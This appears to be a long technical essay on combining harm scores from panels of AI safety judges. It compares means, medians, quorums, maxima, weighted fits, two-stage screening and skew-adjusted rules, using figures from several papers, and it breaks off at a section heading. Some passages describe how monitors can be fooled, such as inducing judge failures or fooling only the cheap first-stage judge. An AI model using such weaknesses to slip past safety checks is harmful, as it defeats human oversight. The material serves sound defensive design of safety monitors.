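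The median is reliable when more than half the judges are roughly right about a message, however wrong the rest are. With an odd number of judges, it reaches the threshold exactly when more than half the scores do, so it is equivalent to a majority vote in which a judge votes "harmful" at 0.2 instead of 0.5. It also gives the same verdict for probabilities and log-odds, because the conversion doesn't change the order of the scores. The drawback is that the median is noisier than the mean. If seven judges have independent, normally distributed errors, their median is only about as precise as the mean of five. The median is the right choice when judges malfunction fairly often and a lone alarm is usually a mistake, but a poor one for harms that only one or two judges can recognise.

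Choosing how many scores to trim means guessing how many judges can fail at once. Dropping one score from each end protects against one failure in each direction, and dropping three from each end of a panel of seven leaves the median. The trimmed mean suits a fairly large panel in which one judge occasionally malfunctions. But it always discards the highest score, even when that score is the only correct one.

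The choice between mean and median often matters in practice. *DLawBench* compared the two on scores from panels of three judges. It reports 168,383 comparisons, although its table adds up to 195,451. The average gap between mean and median was 0.035 to 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on what the judges were scoring. The gap exceeded 0.05 in about half of the cases on the two measures that needed the most professional judgment, and in 26% to 31% on the others. Gaps of that size can easily change a verdict at a threshold of 0.2. The comparison measures only how far the two rules differ, not which was closer to the truth.

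### Can one bad judge ruin the mean?

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, argue that panels of language models shouldn't use the mean. They assume that each judge usually gives scores that are right on average, but can return any score when it fails. They prove that under this model the bias of the mean has no upper limit, however many judges the panel has.

The proof relies on the failed score being as extreme as necessary. To shift the mean of *n* judges by *B*, a judge that fails with probability *α* has to return a score *nB*/*α* away from the truth when it fails. With seven judges, a 10% failure rate and a shift of 0.5, that distance is 35.

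Harm scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so a distance of 35 is impossible. One of *n* judges can move the mean by at most 1/*n*, and if a share *α* of all judgments fail, the average bias is at most *α*. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't apply to harm scores that the system keeps within this range, only to unbounded values such as averaged log-odds, where a single score of 0 counts as minus infinity.

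Serious errors are still possible under the limit of 1/*n*. For seven judges, the limit is 0.14, which is large next to a threshold of 0.2. If the judge that returned 0.90 had failed and returned 0, the mean would have dropped from 0.229 to 0.10 and the system would have allowed the message.

On a bounded scale, the median isn't always safer than the mean. Suppose three judges score an item 0.05 and three score it 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A seventh judge can set the median anywhere between those values, a range of 0.90, but can move the mean by at most about 0.14. The median protects against a bad judge only when the good ones largely agree, which is a weakness when someone is attacking the panel.

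### What happened when judges failed

Acharya and colleagues recommend the geometric median, which is meant for judges that return several scores at once. Each judge's scores form a point in space, with one dimension per score, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. A computer can find it by starting at the mean and repeatedly taking a weighted average, in which each judge's weight is one divided by its distance from the current estimate. Judges far from the others end up with little weight.

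For a single harm score, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With several scores, it can detect a judge whose answers look plausible one by one but are strange as a set. It can also discard a real alarm. Suppose three judges score a message for weapons and hate speech, and return (0.05, 0.10), (0.10, 0.05) and (0.90, 0.05). The geometric median is the second judge's answer, so the weapons score is 0.10, whereas the mean would be 0.35.

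The experiments used 13 open-weight models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, on three benchmarks of AI answer quality. HelpSteer 2 has human ratings from 0 to 4 on five attributes, such as correctness. HelpSteer 3 has human preferences between two answers, and UltraFeedback has ratings by GPT-4. The researchers formed panels of three judges and replaced up to 50% of the individual judgments with one of four kinds of failure. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) in points on the rating scale.

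| What a failed judge returned | Geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|
| Zero on every attribute | Errors within 0.3 points of each other |
| The mirror image of the correct ratings | Errors within 0.3 points of each other |
| The lowest or highest rating, at random, for each attribute | 1.18 against about 1.45 (HelpSteer 2, one panel, 30% failures) |
| Numbers that could be far off the scale | About 9.2 against about 4,951 (HelpSteer 2, 40% failures) |

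The enormous gap in the last row comes from ratings outside the 0 to 4 scale, which any working system should reject. Rejecting them would make an error of 4,951 impossible. The geometric median is also useless here, since its error of 9.2 is more than twice the length of the scale. When 40% of judgments fail independently, at least two of the three judges fail on 35% of items, and a median of three is unreliable on those items.

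The third row is better evidence for the geometric median, because the failed ratings stay on the scale and the error is still 19% lower with the same three judges. Taking an ordinary median of each attribute did less well in that row, though it nearly matched the geometric median on the off-scale failures.

To test the effect of ordinary imprecision, the researchers ran a control experiment in which they replaced a share of the judgments with the correct ratings plus random noise (standard deviation 0.8 points). The mean then did slightly better than the geometric median, as theory predicts. All the rules improved as the share of replaced judgments rose, probably because the noisy ratings were closer to the truth than the judges' own. With no injected failures, the geometric median's error was typically 0.9% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4%.

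That protection has little downside when rating answers, where an error in either direction counts the same. But the median is more stable because it ignores outliers, and in a safety filter an ignored outlier may be a correct warning of harm. The trimmed mean might have been a compromise, but the researchers tested it only in a simulation. It did worse than the geometric median when 30% of judges were corrupted and only half that share was trimmed.

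### A failed reply is not a score of zero

For safety panels, the study's most useful finding may be how often judges fail without any attack. A program called a parser extracts the score from a judge's text, and in this study it recorded zeros when the judge refused to answer or got the format wrong. This happened on average in 0.6% of judgments on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3. For the smallest judge, Gemma-4B, the rate on HelpSteer 3 was 33%.

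Zero means "harmless" on a harm scale, not "terrible" as it would on a quality scale, so a failed reply scored as zero silently counts towards letting the message through. A safety-trained judge may also be more likely to refuse when the message is dangerous, which would concentrate these false zeros on the messages that matter most.

Suppose that the judge with the 0.90 had failed to answer. The mean depends on what the system records in its place.

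| Treatment of the missing score | Mean | Verdict at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Record 0 | 0.10 | Allow |
| Leave it out | 0.12 | Allow |
| Use the rate of harm among this judge's past failures, here 30% | 0.14 | Allow |
| Record 1 | 0.24 | Flag |

Leaving the score out is reasonable if failures are unrelated to harm, as with a network fault. It amounts to assuming that the missing judge would have given the average of the other scores. If a judge fails more often on harmful messages, the failure is evidence of harm, and the third treatment uses it. For that treatment, the operator needs labelled examples of messages on which the judge failed, with the same share of harm as in real traffic. Recording a score of 1 is too drastic for most systems, because during an outage of one judge it would flag every message whose other six scores averaged at least 0.07.

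Leaving out a score can also change how the remaining scores are combined. *DLawBench* excludes a judge that comes from the same company as the model under test, then averages the two remaining scores because two scores have no majority. If three judges score a message 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, the median is 0.10 and the system allows the message. Without the first judge, the average is 0.25 and the system flags it. Without the third, the average is 0.075 and the system still allows it.

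A sensible procedure is to record a failed judgment as missing, retry once with stricter formatting instructions, and then call a backup judge. If too few judges return a score, the message should go to a person or to a more restricted model, because allowing it by default would let harmful messages through during an outage. The operator should also track each judge's failure rate separately for harmful and harmless messages. A rising rate on harmful ones could mean someone has found a way to make the judge fail.

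### Averaging inside one judge

A similar choice between averages arises within a single judge. When a language model rates a text from 1 to 9, it assigns a probability to each rating, and most systems keep only the most likely one. Suppose a judge of harm gives a 55% probability to 1 and 45% to 8. The most likely rating and the median are both 1, but the mean is 4.15.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared these methods using GPT-4o and three smaller models. The task was to identify which of two texts people had judged better. The mean was more accurate than the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the models rated each text separately and gave no written reasoning, using the mean instead of the most likely rating raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.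 The median of the distribution reached only 84.6% and 73.6%.

Much of the mean's advantage came from pairs where the model's most likely rating was the same for both texts. These ties made up 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and the mean picked the right text in about 70% of them. Breaking ties matters less when comparing one message with a threshold, so the gain for a safety filter could be smaller. For a yes-or-no question, the mean is the probability of "harmful".

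Asking the judge to reason before rating often removed the benefit of using the mean. After writing an explanation, the models put nearly all the probability on one rating, so the mean was almost the same as the most likely rating. Llama's accuracy using the mean was 72.7% with reasoning and 79.3% without it.

Wang and colleagues also tested a risk-averse mean, which lowers each text's average rating by an amount that depends on how far the distribution extends below that average. This improved accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points in three comparisons and reduced it by 0.1 in the fourth. Low ratings were bad in that task, so on a scale where high scores mean more harm, the adjustment would need to raise the average. The evidence for doing this is weak, and if the score is already a calibrated probability, the adjustment counts the seriousness of missed harms twice.

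### Giving better judges more weight

All the rules so far treat the judges as equally informative, which they rarely are. If the judges' errors are independent, Hu's figures imply that changing a vote from "harmless" to "harmful" should raise the log-odds of harm by 2.04 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B. OLMo's vote should therefore count nearly three times as much as Llama's.

An operator with labelled messages can estimate such weights by fitting a logistic model:

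log-odds of harm = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the judges' calibrated log-odds, and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are their weights. The model splits the weight among judges that repeat each other's information. If all the weights are equal, the model reduces to averaging the log-odds and fitting one more curve, as in the previous section.

The ordinary fit minimises the sum of −log *p* over the harmful messages plus the sum of −log(1 − *p*) over the harmless ones. A cost-weighted fit multiplies the sum for the harmful messages by *R*, and the right threshold becomes 0.5, as it did for the reweighted probabilities. If the model describes the data well, this flags nearly the same messages as an ordinary fit with a threshold of 1/(1 + *R*). The two fits can choose different weights when the model is too simple, much as unequal costs changed the best weights for judges with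 skewed errors. The ordinary fit is usually better because its output is a probability, which the operator can check and reuse if the costs change.

*AID* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) combines eight detectors of toxic or hateful language with learned weights that depend on the text, so a detector of threats can count for more on a threatening message. The results are given as AUC, the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. On a mixture of toxic and offensive texts, the learned weights reached 0.92, compared with 0.71 for the plain average, 0.74 for the maximum and 0.77 for the best single detector.

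Those detectors were weak ones that the researchers had built for the experiment. When they combined three publicly available detectors instead, the learned weights beat the plain average by only 0.01 (0.93 against 0.92 for hate speech, and 0.96 against 0.95 for offensive language). The gain was also small for two detectors of the same type (0.94 against 0.92), but much larger when one of the two was of a different type (0.92 against 0.70). Much of the benefit may therefore come from putting mismatched scores on a common scale, which calibration does more simply. The paper uses no cost ratio, and it is inconsistent about whether a high score means safe or unsafe, so its results for the maximum need some caution.

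### Why learned weights can fail

Liu, James and colleagues (2026) provide a tougher test in *JudgeMoE*. Their system also chooses weights for each text, then combines the full rating distributions of six small language models. The models rated the quality of summaries, dialogues, translations and other texts. They measured how closely the ranking of the texts matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

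Across ten test conditions, the learned weights averaged 0.383 and equal weights 0.304. Fixed weights based on the judges' error correlations reached 0.341, as did the best single judge in each condition. The researchers consider the learned weights' lead over these two inconclusive. On the eight conditions with separate data for choosing and testing a method, a fixed pool did better than the learned weights. It reached 0.337, while the learned weights reached 0.298 in one analysis and 0.315 in another.

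In one translation test, adding a good judge made the learned weights perform worse. COMET, a specialised program for rating translations, scored 0.433 by itself. Adding it to a panel of three language models lowered the result with learned weights from 0.247 to 0.162, while the result with equal weights rose from 0.203 to 0.393. Liu and colleagues think COMET's scores behaved too differently from those of the language models. In another translation test, the system scored only 0.038 even though it had learned to give a harmful judge almost no weight. Removing weak judges and retraining on the best two raised the result to 0.165.

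Learned weights also generalized poorly to new data. The researchers trained a three-judge version on ratings and preferences, then tested it on three other collections of human preferences, using two rating scales for each. It beat equal weights in three of the six comparisons and the best single judge in only one.

A safety panel has the same difficulty, with fewer useful labels. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 messages contains about ten harmful ones. A judge that misses 10% of harm would miss about one of them, but a judge that misses 30% would still have a 15% chance of missing at most one. Ten examples are too few to tell those two judges apart reliably, let alone to set weights for seven. A cost-weighted fit with *R* = 4 counts each harmful example four times but adds no information, so the weights depend even more on which ten harmful messages were sampled.

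A small training set can sometimes be enough. The system in *AID* scored 0.89 with 200 labelled texts and 0.92 with 2,000. But its training and test texts came from the same distribution. In real use, a new kind of attack can change which judges should get the most weight.

One cautious approach is to start from equal weights and move only part of the way towards the learned ones. If a fit gives three judges weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, moving halfway from equal weights of one third gives about 0.52, 0.27 and 0.22. The move should be smaller when there are fewer labelled harms.

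It also helps to treat learned weights as one option among several. Liu and colleagues used validation data to choose between the best single judge, a fixed pool of all six judges, a smaller fixed pool and learned weights. The chosen options averaged 0.373 across the eight conditions, which was better than always using the full fixed pool or always using learned weights, and close to the 0.379 possible with hindsight.

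## Flagging on a few alarms: maximum, high quantiles and vote quorums

Averaging lets six low harm scores outweigh one high score. The alternative is to set a minimum number of alarms and flag the message whenever at least that many judges raise one.

### One family of rules

A quorum of *k* flags a message when the panel's *k*-th highest score reaches the level that counts as a vote. Using the maximum score is the case *k* = 1, and using the median of seven scores is the case *k* = 4.

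A quorum therefore has two settings, the number of votes required and the minimum score that counts as a vote. In the running example (0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90), a quorum of two flags the message if the minimum is 0.20 and allows it if the minimum is 0.21.

A quantile can fall between two neighbouring quorums. With linear interpolation, the 0.8 quantile of the seven scores (0.19) lies between the third-highest and second-highest scores, and the 0.9 quantile (0.48) lies between the second-highest and highest. At the threshold of 0.2, the 0.8 quantile allows the message and the 0.9 quantile flags it. The decision changes at the 0.833 quantile, which is the second-highest score. A cost ratio of 4 does not justify choosing the 0.8 quantile, because the lin-lin result applies to quantiles of the outcome, not of the scores.

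The same quantile also falls at a different rank in panels of different sizes. With three judges, the 0.8 quantile gives the top score 60% of the weight, so scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90 produce 0.58. With six judges it is the second-highest score, and with eleven it is the third-highest. If an outage cuts a panel from seven judges to three, a lone alarm that would not have triggered a flag before will now trigger one.

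### Why the maximum drifts upward

Each extra judge adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose every judge's log-odds on harmless messages are normally distributed with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judges err independently. A typical harmless score is then about 0.05.

| Judges | Typical maximum on a harmless message | Harmless messages flagged at 0.2 | Threshold that keeps false alarms at 5.3% |
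|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5.3% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 32% | 0.36 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 56% | 0.42 |

With 15 judges, the typical harmless message has a maximum score over the threshold. An operator therefore has to reset the threshold after adding judges, and also after losing one, because the maximum then tends to fall and more harmful messages are missed.

Real judges share errors, which slows the drift, and adding near-copies of one model causes almost none. The new threshold therefore has to come from labelled messages, not from a formula like the one behind this table. Another option is to fit a calibration curve that converts the maximum into a probability of harm. The threshold of 0.2 is then right again until the panel changes.

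The maximum is easiest to defend when the judges look for different things. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with a general safe-or-unsafe check, a check for categories of harm and a check for jailbreak tactics. Its rules let the two specialised checks override a "safe" verdict from the general one. Such an override can only increase the share of harm caught, but it may add false alarms.

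### How many votes should it take?

Suppose five judges each catch 80% of harmful messages and flag 10% of harmless ones, their errors are independent, and 5% of messages are harmful. The number of judges that flag a message then follows a binomial distribution within each group, harmful and harmless.

| Votes needed | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Missed harms per 10,000 messages | False alarms per 10,000 messages |
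|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.97% | 41% | 0.2 | 3,890 |
| Two | 99.3% | 8.1% | 3.4 | 774 |
| Three | 94.2% | 0.86% | 29 | 81 |
| Four | 73.7% | 0.05% | 131 | 4 |
| Five | 32.8% | 0.001% | 336 | 0.1 |

Going from three votes to two catches about 26 more harmful messages and adds 693 false alarms, or 27 for each extra catch. Going from two votes to one catches only three more and adds over 3,100 false alarms, or about 970 each. A quorum of three is therefore cheapest up to a cost ratio of about 27, two is cheapest up to about 970, and one is cheapest only beyond that. (Below a ratio of 0.75, four votes would be better than three.)

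Comparing the probability of harm with the threshold gives the same answer. A message with exactly three "harmful" votes is harmful 57% of the time, and one with exactly two is harmful 3.6% of the time. The gap is this large because each vote that changes from "harmless" to "harmful" multiplies the odds of harm by 36. With *R* = 4 and a threshold of 0.2, the system should flag messages with at least three "harmful" votes, which happens to be a simple majority.

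I would not have guessed these numbers from the usual advice that costly misses call for the most sensitive rule.

Even if a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, requiring two votes to flag a message is better than requiring one. A ratio of 1,000, as for weapons, barely justifies acting on a single vote. If only 1% of messages are harmful, the two crossing points rise to about 140 and 5,100, because there is less harm to catch and there are more harmless messages to flag by mistake.

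### Shared errors can move the answer either way

The binomial arithmetic fails when judges make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that high-accuracy frontier models used as judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

One correction is to use the beta-binomial distribution, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) does for juries of language models. This distribution assumes that messages vary in difficulty, so each message has its own probability of a "harmful" vote. If judges vote "harmful" with average probability *p* and their votes have correlation *r*, that probability follows a beta distribution with parameters *ps* and (1 − *p*)*s*, where *s* = 1/*r* − 1.

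Errors can also be all-or-nothing. Suppose that all the judges miss the same 7% of harmful messages and flag the same 3.2% of harmless ones, and that they err independently on the rest. Each judge still catches 80% of harmful messages and flags 10% of harmless ones, and the correlation is still 0.3. The table compares the two patterns.

| Votes needed | Independent errors | Graded difficulty | All-or-nothing errors |
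|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.97% caught, 41% false alarms | 97.7%, 27% | 93.0%, 33% |
| Two | 99.3%, 8.1% | 92.9%, 13% | 92.9%, 7.3% |
| Three | 94.2%, 0.86% | 85.0%, 6.4% | 91.0%, 3.5% |
| Cost ratio above which one vote is cheapest | 970 | 55 | 3,100 |

With graded difficulty, a lone vote is often the only sign of a harmful message that most judges find hard, so a quorum of one becomes worthwhile much sooner. With all-or-nothing errors, lowering the quorum from two to one catches almost no additional harms, because most of the harms missed by a quorum of two are flagged by no judge. The best quorum at *R* = 4 also rises from three votes to four under graded difficulty. An operator that knows only the correlation can't tell which column applies, and has to count how often each number of votes occurs on labelled messages.

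*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* tested how much this matters, using 174,384 votes from 28 models on fact-checking, mathematics, code review and common misconceptions. The researchers chose each committee's quorum on half the items and measured its cost on the other half. A majority vote cost 60.25 units. Choosing the quorum based on the costs of errors, while assuming the models erred independently, reduced this to 52.50, and also modelling shared errors reduced it to 50.77. The two methods gave different quorums in 41% of cases, but taking the costs into account accounted for about four fifths of the total reduction. If 5% of items were harmful, the costs in the study would correspond to ratios from about 5 to 76, so the results offer little evidence about catastrophic harms.

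### When each judge is already cautious

The advice so far assumes that each judge's error rates are fixed. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) studies groups whose members first adjust their own cutoffs to the costs, as an animal listening for predators might, and this adjustment can reverse the advice.

In their model, each member receives a noisy signal with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when there is no threat and on 1 when there is. In a large group, the share voting "threat" is close to the members' catch rate when the threat is real and close to their false-alarm rate when it isn't. A quorum separates the two cases only if it lies between those rates. The table applies the model to a threat that is present 5% of the time.

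| Cost ratio | Each member catches | Each member falsely flags | Share of votes the quorum should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.5% | 2% | Between 2% and 14.5% |
| 100 | 98% | 88% | Between 88% and 98% |

If an operator has already lowered the score at which each member votes to flag because misses do more harm than false alarms, it should set a high quorum. Lowering the score and also flagging on a single vote corrects for the same harm twice. The operator should choose the score and the quorum together, by adding up the misses and false alarms, weighted by harm, that each combination produces on labelled messages.

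The same condition shows when a majority vote can't work. In one of their simulations, the penalty for a false alarm was ten times that for a miss, and the threat was present 70% of the time. As the group grew, a majority vote's accuracy settled at 30%, while accuracy with a quorum of 3.5% approached 100%. Most of the 14 models that Jain and colleagues tested caught less than 25% of the bad programming feedback, which helps explain why a quorum of four beat a majority there.

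Marshall and colleagues assume independent errors and large groups. A panel of five can't have a quorum between 2% and 14.5%, since one vote is already 20% of the panel.

### What happened in real panels

*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a quorum of two out of three on replies from five open chat models to 5,000 prompts. It tried all 20 possible panels of three drawn from six small judges, with 4 to 9 billion parameters each. A much larger model supplied the reference labels. A second model agreed with it on 99 of 100 sampled replies, though only nine of those were harmful by either model's account.

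The chance that a reply was harmful rose with each additional vote, and the biggest jump was between one vote and two. But more votes don't always make harm more likely. In the all-or-nothing example above, a message with four votes out of five is more likely to be harmful than one with all five, because a unanimous vote is often for one of the harmless messages that alarm the whole panel.

The median results across the 20 panels varied greatly between chat models:

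| Model that wrote the replies | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Flagged replies that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 43.6% | 3.5% | 52.5% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 4.7% | 28.7% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 10.8% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 12.9% | 27.0% |

The panels missed more than half of the harmful replies from four of the five models, so Chen and colleagues describe the system as triage, not as a complete safeguard. For phi-4, which rarely wrote anything harmful, fewer than one flag in ten was correct. Those flags would be worthwhile only if a missed harm were at least 11 times as bad as a false alarm. For GLM-4-9B-Chat, the same quorum would make sense even if the two errors were equally bad.

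Mixing models didn't always help. Compared with three runs of Llama-3.1-8B, the mixed panels had fewer false alarms on both GLM models but more than twice as many on both Qwen models, where they also caught more harm. Chen and colleagues suggest matching the response to the vote count by logging messages with one vote, sending those with two to a stronger reviewer, and applying the strictest measures to those with three. This uses the votes better than a single cutoff does, especially when a second review takes few resources.

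Their software counted malformed answers as "safe", which they call conservative because it avoids false alarms, but it is the opposite when missed harms are worse than false alarms. Jain and colleagues had the same problem when 9.7% of their judges' verdicts were missing. Their majority rule accepted feedback only if eight of the 14 judges approved it, so every missing verdict counted as a rejection. Filling in most of the missing verdicts cut the rule's largest error in estimating the share of good feedback from 14.8 to 4.8 percentage points. The results of the rule that needed four rejections hardly changed. "Flag if two of five judges object" and "allow only if four of five approve" are the same rule when every judge answers, but a missing answer counts as approval in the first and as an objection in the second.

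*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel that the industry group MLCommons uses to grade chatbots. The panel combines specialised safety classifiers with general language models, and judges replies to 12,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons compared several combining rules and gave priority to the one with the fewest missed violations and the most repeatable results. It keeps the models and the rule secret so that developers can't use the panel as a filter and get a perfect score for a chatbot that isn't perfectly safe. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the rule is a maximum, a quorum or something else.

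Flagging on a few alarms produces a high rate of false alarms. Most grades compare a chatbot with a reference system that the same panel has judged, which cancels only part of the effect of these false alarms, although Ghosh and colleagues argue that it cancels most of it. Suppose that the panel catches every violation but also flags 2% of acceptable replies. A chatbot with 1% real violations scores 2.98%, and a reference system with 2% scores 3.96%. The chatbot has half the reference system's violation rate, which should earn "Very Good", but its measured ratio is 0.75, so it gets "Good". The top grade requires a score of at most 0.1%, and with this panel even a chatbot with no violations would score 2%.

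### Trying again instead of refusing

When the panel flags a model's reply, the system can discard it and generate another instead of refusing. Watts and Sokol's *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* calls this repeated checking with regeneration. With this approach, a false alarm leads only to another attempt, which makes a strict quorum much more practical.

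In the test, each reply went through six checks and needed four approvals, so three objections were enough to reject it. In one task, a user pressed GPT-4o-mini to accept a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. The failure rate fell from 62% to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked reply. In the other task, a customer-service bot had to keep a password secret, and failures fell from 22% to 3.2%. The panel rejected 137 replies in this second task, only one of which was acceptable.

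With well-chosen quorums, failures should fall exponentially as spending rises. Watts and Sokol estimate that 109 to 160 times the basic cost would bring them down to one in a trillion. I'd be wary of that extrapolation,

 which rests on no more than 100 sampled replies per task. It requires at least one good reply to win approval more often than every bad one, and a small sample can't rule out a rare bad reply that checkers like.

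Their simpler estimate, which treats all bad replies as equally easy to catch, predicted 2.2% failures in the password task instead of the actual 3.2%. Suppose a tenth of the bot's bad replies passed 95% of checks, about the same as its good ones. Even if all six checks had to approve, about 2.7% of the accepted replies would be bad, and adding more checks of the same kind would hardly lower that figure. Regenerating replies until one passes favours the bad replies that the checks miss.

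### Two-stage screening

Running a whole panel on every message is expensive. According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have described systems in which a cheap judge screens the traffic and a more expensive one examines only part of it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version. The first judge is a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the protected model's internal activity and so adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier. The system then combined the two judges' log-odds, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and would have refused 0.05% of the traffic. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier system that ran a full classifier on everything.

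The second judge can correct the first judge's false alarms but not its missed harms, because it sees only the messages the first judge flags. In that trial, it cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it. If the first judge misses 2% of harmful messages and the second misses 5% of the harmful messages it receives, the system misses 6.9%. Even with a perfect second judge, it would still miss 2%. The first judge's threshold should therefore be low. In an earlier two-stage version, Anthropic set the first stage to catch the vast majority of known attacks.

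Adding a first judge that uses little compute can sometimes give better results than using the more compute-intensive judge alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw this in some of their tests in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They attribute it to the two judges making different mistakes, so that a lenient first stage removes many messages the second would have flagged wrongly and few it would have flagged rightly. They warn that this may not hold against attackers, who need only fool the weaker judge.

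Some systems have two cutoffs. They allow messages below the lower one, flag those above the upper one, and send the rest to the second judge. The second judge then can't correct the first judge's most confident false alarms either. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used this design to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Sending about 8% of cases to the second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a lower error than sending it all of them, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

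The costs should determine the cutoffs. Suppose the second judge is always right, a false alarm costs 1, and consulting the judge costs *c*. Consulting it is worthwhile when *c* is less than both *pR*, the expected cost of allowing the message, and 1 − *p*, the expected cost of flagging it. With *R* = 4 and *c* = 0.1, it is worthwhile for any *p* between 0.025 and 0.9. This range extends much further above the threshold of 0.2 than below it.

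Programmers often use a symmetric margin anyway. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that a wider margin costs more but misses fewer harmful messages. For toxic language, where the threshold was 0.15, a margin of 0.15 sent most messages to the last stage because it reached down to zero, where most harmless messages score.

### The maximum over a long text

A probe can score a text at every token (a word or part of a word), and these scores also have to be combined. Averaging them dilutes a short harmful passage. If 500 tokens out of 900,000 are harmful, they get less than 0.06% of the weight in the mean. Taking the maximum catches the passage, but it gives every token a chance to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a spurious high score, a harmless text of 900,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 59% of the time.

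A compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest average, so that one odd token isn't enough. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares the three approaches on very long prompts:

| How the probe combines its token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the whole text | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 0% | 82.1% |
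| Highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The probes differed in other ways too, and another probe that used plain maxima flagged only 6.5% of the long harmless prompts while missing no attacks. But the researchers had set every threshold on short prompts. Moving to long ones is like enlarging a panel from a few judges to several hundred thousand, which pushes the maximum score up and probably explains some of the 82.1%.

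Those thresholds came from a formula that gave the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the missed attack rate. Because the weights apply to rates, not to individual errors, a missed attack can still count as worse than a false alarm. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, the 10-to-1 weighting implies that a missed attack is about 100 times as bad.

Training a probe on long prompts also worked. The probe missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, but cost 22 times as much to train.

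## Rules that respond to skewed scores

In the running example, one score of 0.90 is far above six low ones, so the scores have a long tail on the harmful side. The maximum is always the most extreme score in such a tail, while the median stays the same however extreme that score is. A skew-aware rule measures how lopsided the scores are and adjusts the result accordingly.

Pinneri and Louizos move the combined score away from the tail, on the assumption that the tail is an error. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2024) uses past outcomes to decide whether to move the score away from the tail or towards it. For the same seven scores, Pinneri and Louizos's method gives about 0.09 or 0.14, while the skew-adjusted method can give 0.32 or 0.16, depending on the past outcomes.

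### Bowley's measure

Pinneri and Louizos measure skew with a formula named after the statistician Arthur Bowley. According to Pasquazzi (2024), in *Finite population inference for skewness measures*, the idea goes back to a 1901 textbook in which Bowley discussed engineers' wages without writing the formula down. It is

(*Q*₃ + *Q*₁ − 2*Q*₂)/(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁),

where *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and *Q*₃ are the 0.25 quantile, the median and the 0.75 quantile. The result is 0 if the median is halfway between the other two, and it approaches 1 or −1 as the median gets close to one of them. A positive value means a longer stretch on the high side.

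On the log-odds scale, the running example has quartiles of −2.32 and −1.56 and a median of −1.99, so its skewness is 0.14. This is surprisingly small given the obvious outlier of 0.90, but the calculation doesn't use that score. With seven scores, the quartiles depend only on the second, third, fifth and sixth, so the skewness would still be 0.14 if the top score were 0.21 or 0.9999. Arachchige and Prendergast (2019), in *Mean skewness measures*, list this insensitivity to the outer tails as one of the main drawbacks of quartile measures.

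### Moving away from the tail

The method of Pinneri and Louizos starts with a single answer from an AI model. A language model paraphrases the answer several times, and a judge scores every version. The rule then converts the scores to log-odds, computes Bowley's skewness, and uses it to pick a percentile. The table gives the percentiles Pinneri and Louizos suggested, converted from safety scores to harm scores, and the value each would produce for the running example.

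| Shape of the scores | Percentile of the harm scores | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| A few versions look more harmful than the rest | 25th | 0.09 |
| Roughly symmetric | 60th | 0.14 |
| A few versions look safer than the rest | 75th | 0.17 |

Pinneri and Louizos give no number for the skewness at which scores count as skewed. In the running example, a cutoff of 0.1 gives a result of 0.09, and a cutoff of 0.2 gives 0.14. The choice doesn't affect the verdict here, because all three values are below the flagging threshold of 0.2. This rule can't flag the message, however high the top score is.

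They call the rule conservative, and for two of the three shapes it is, because it picks a harm score above the median. In the third, where a few versions look more harmful than the rest, it picks a score below the median. This makes it less cautious than the median in the case where a lone alarm might be right.

### Six guard models, before and after

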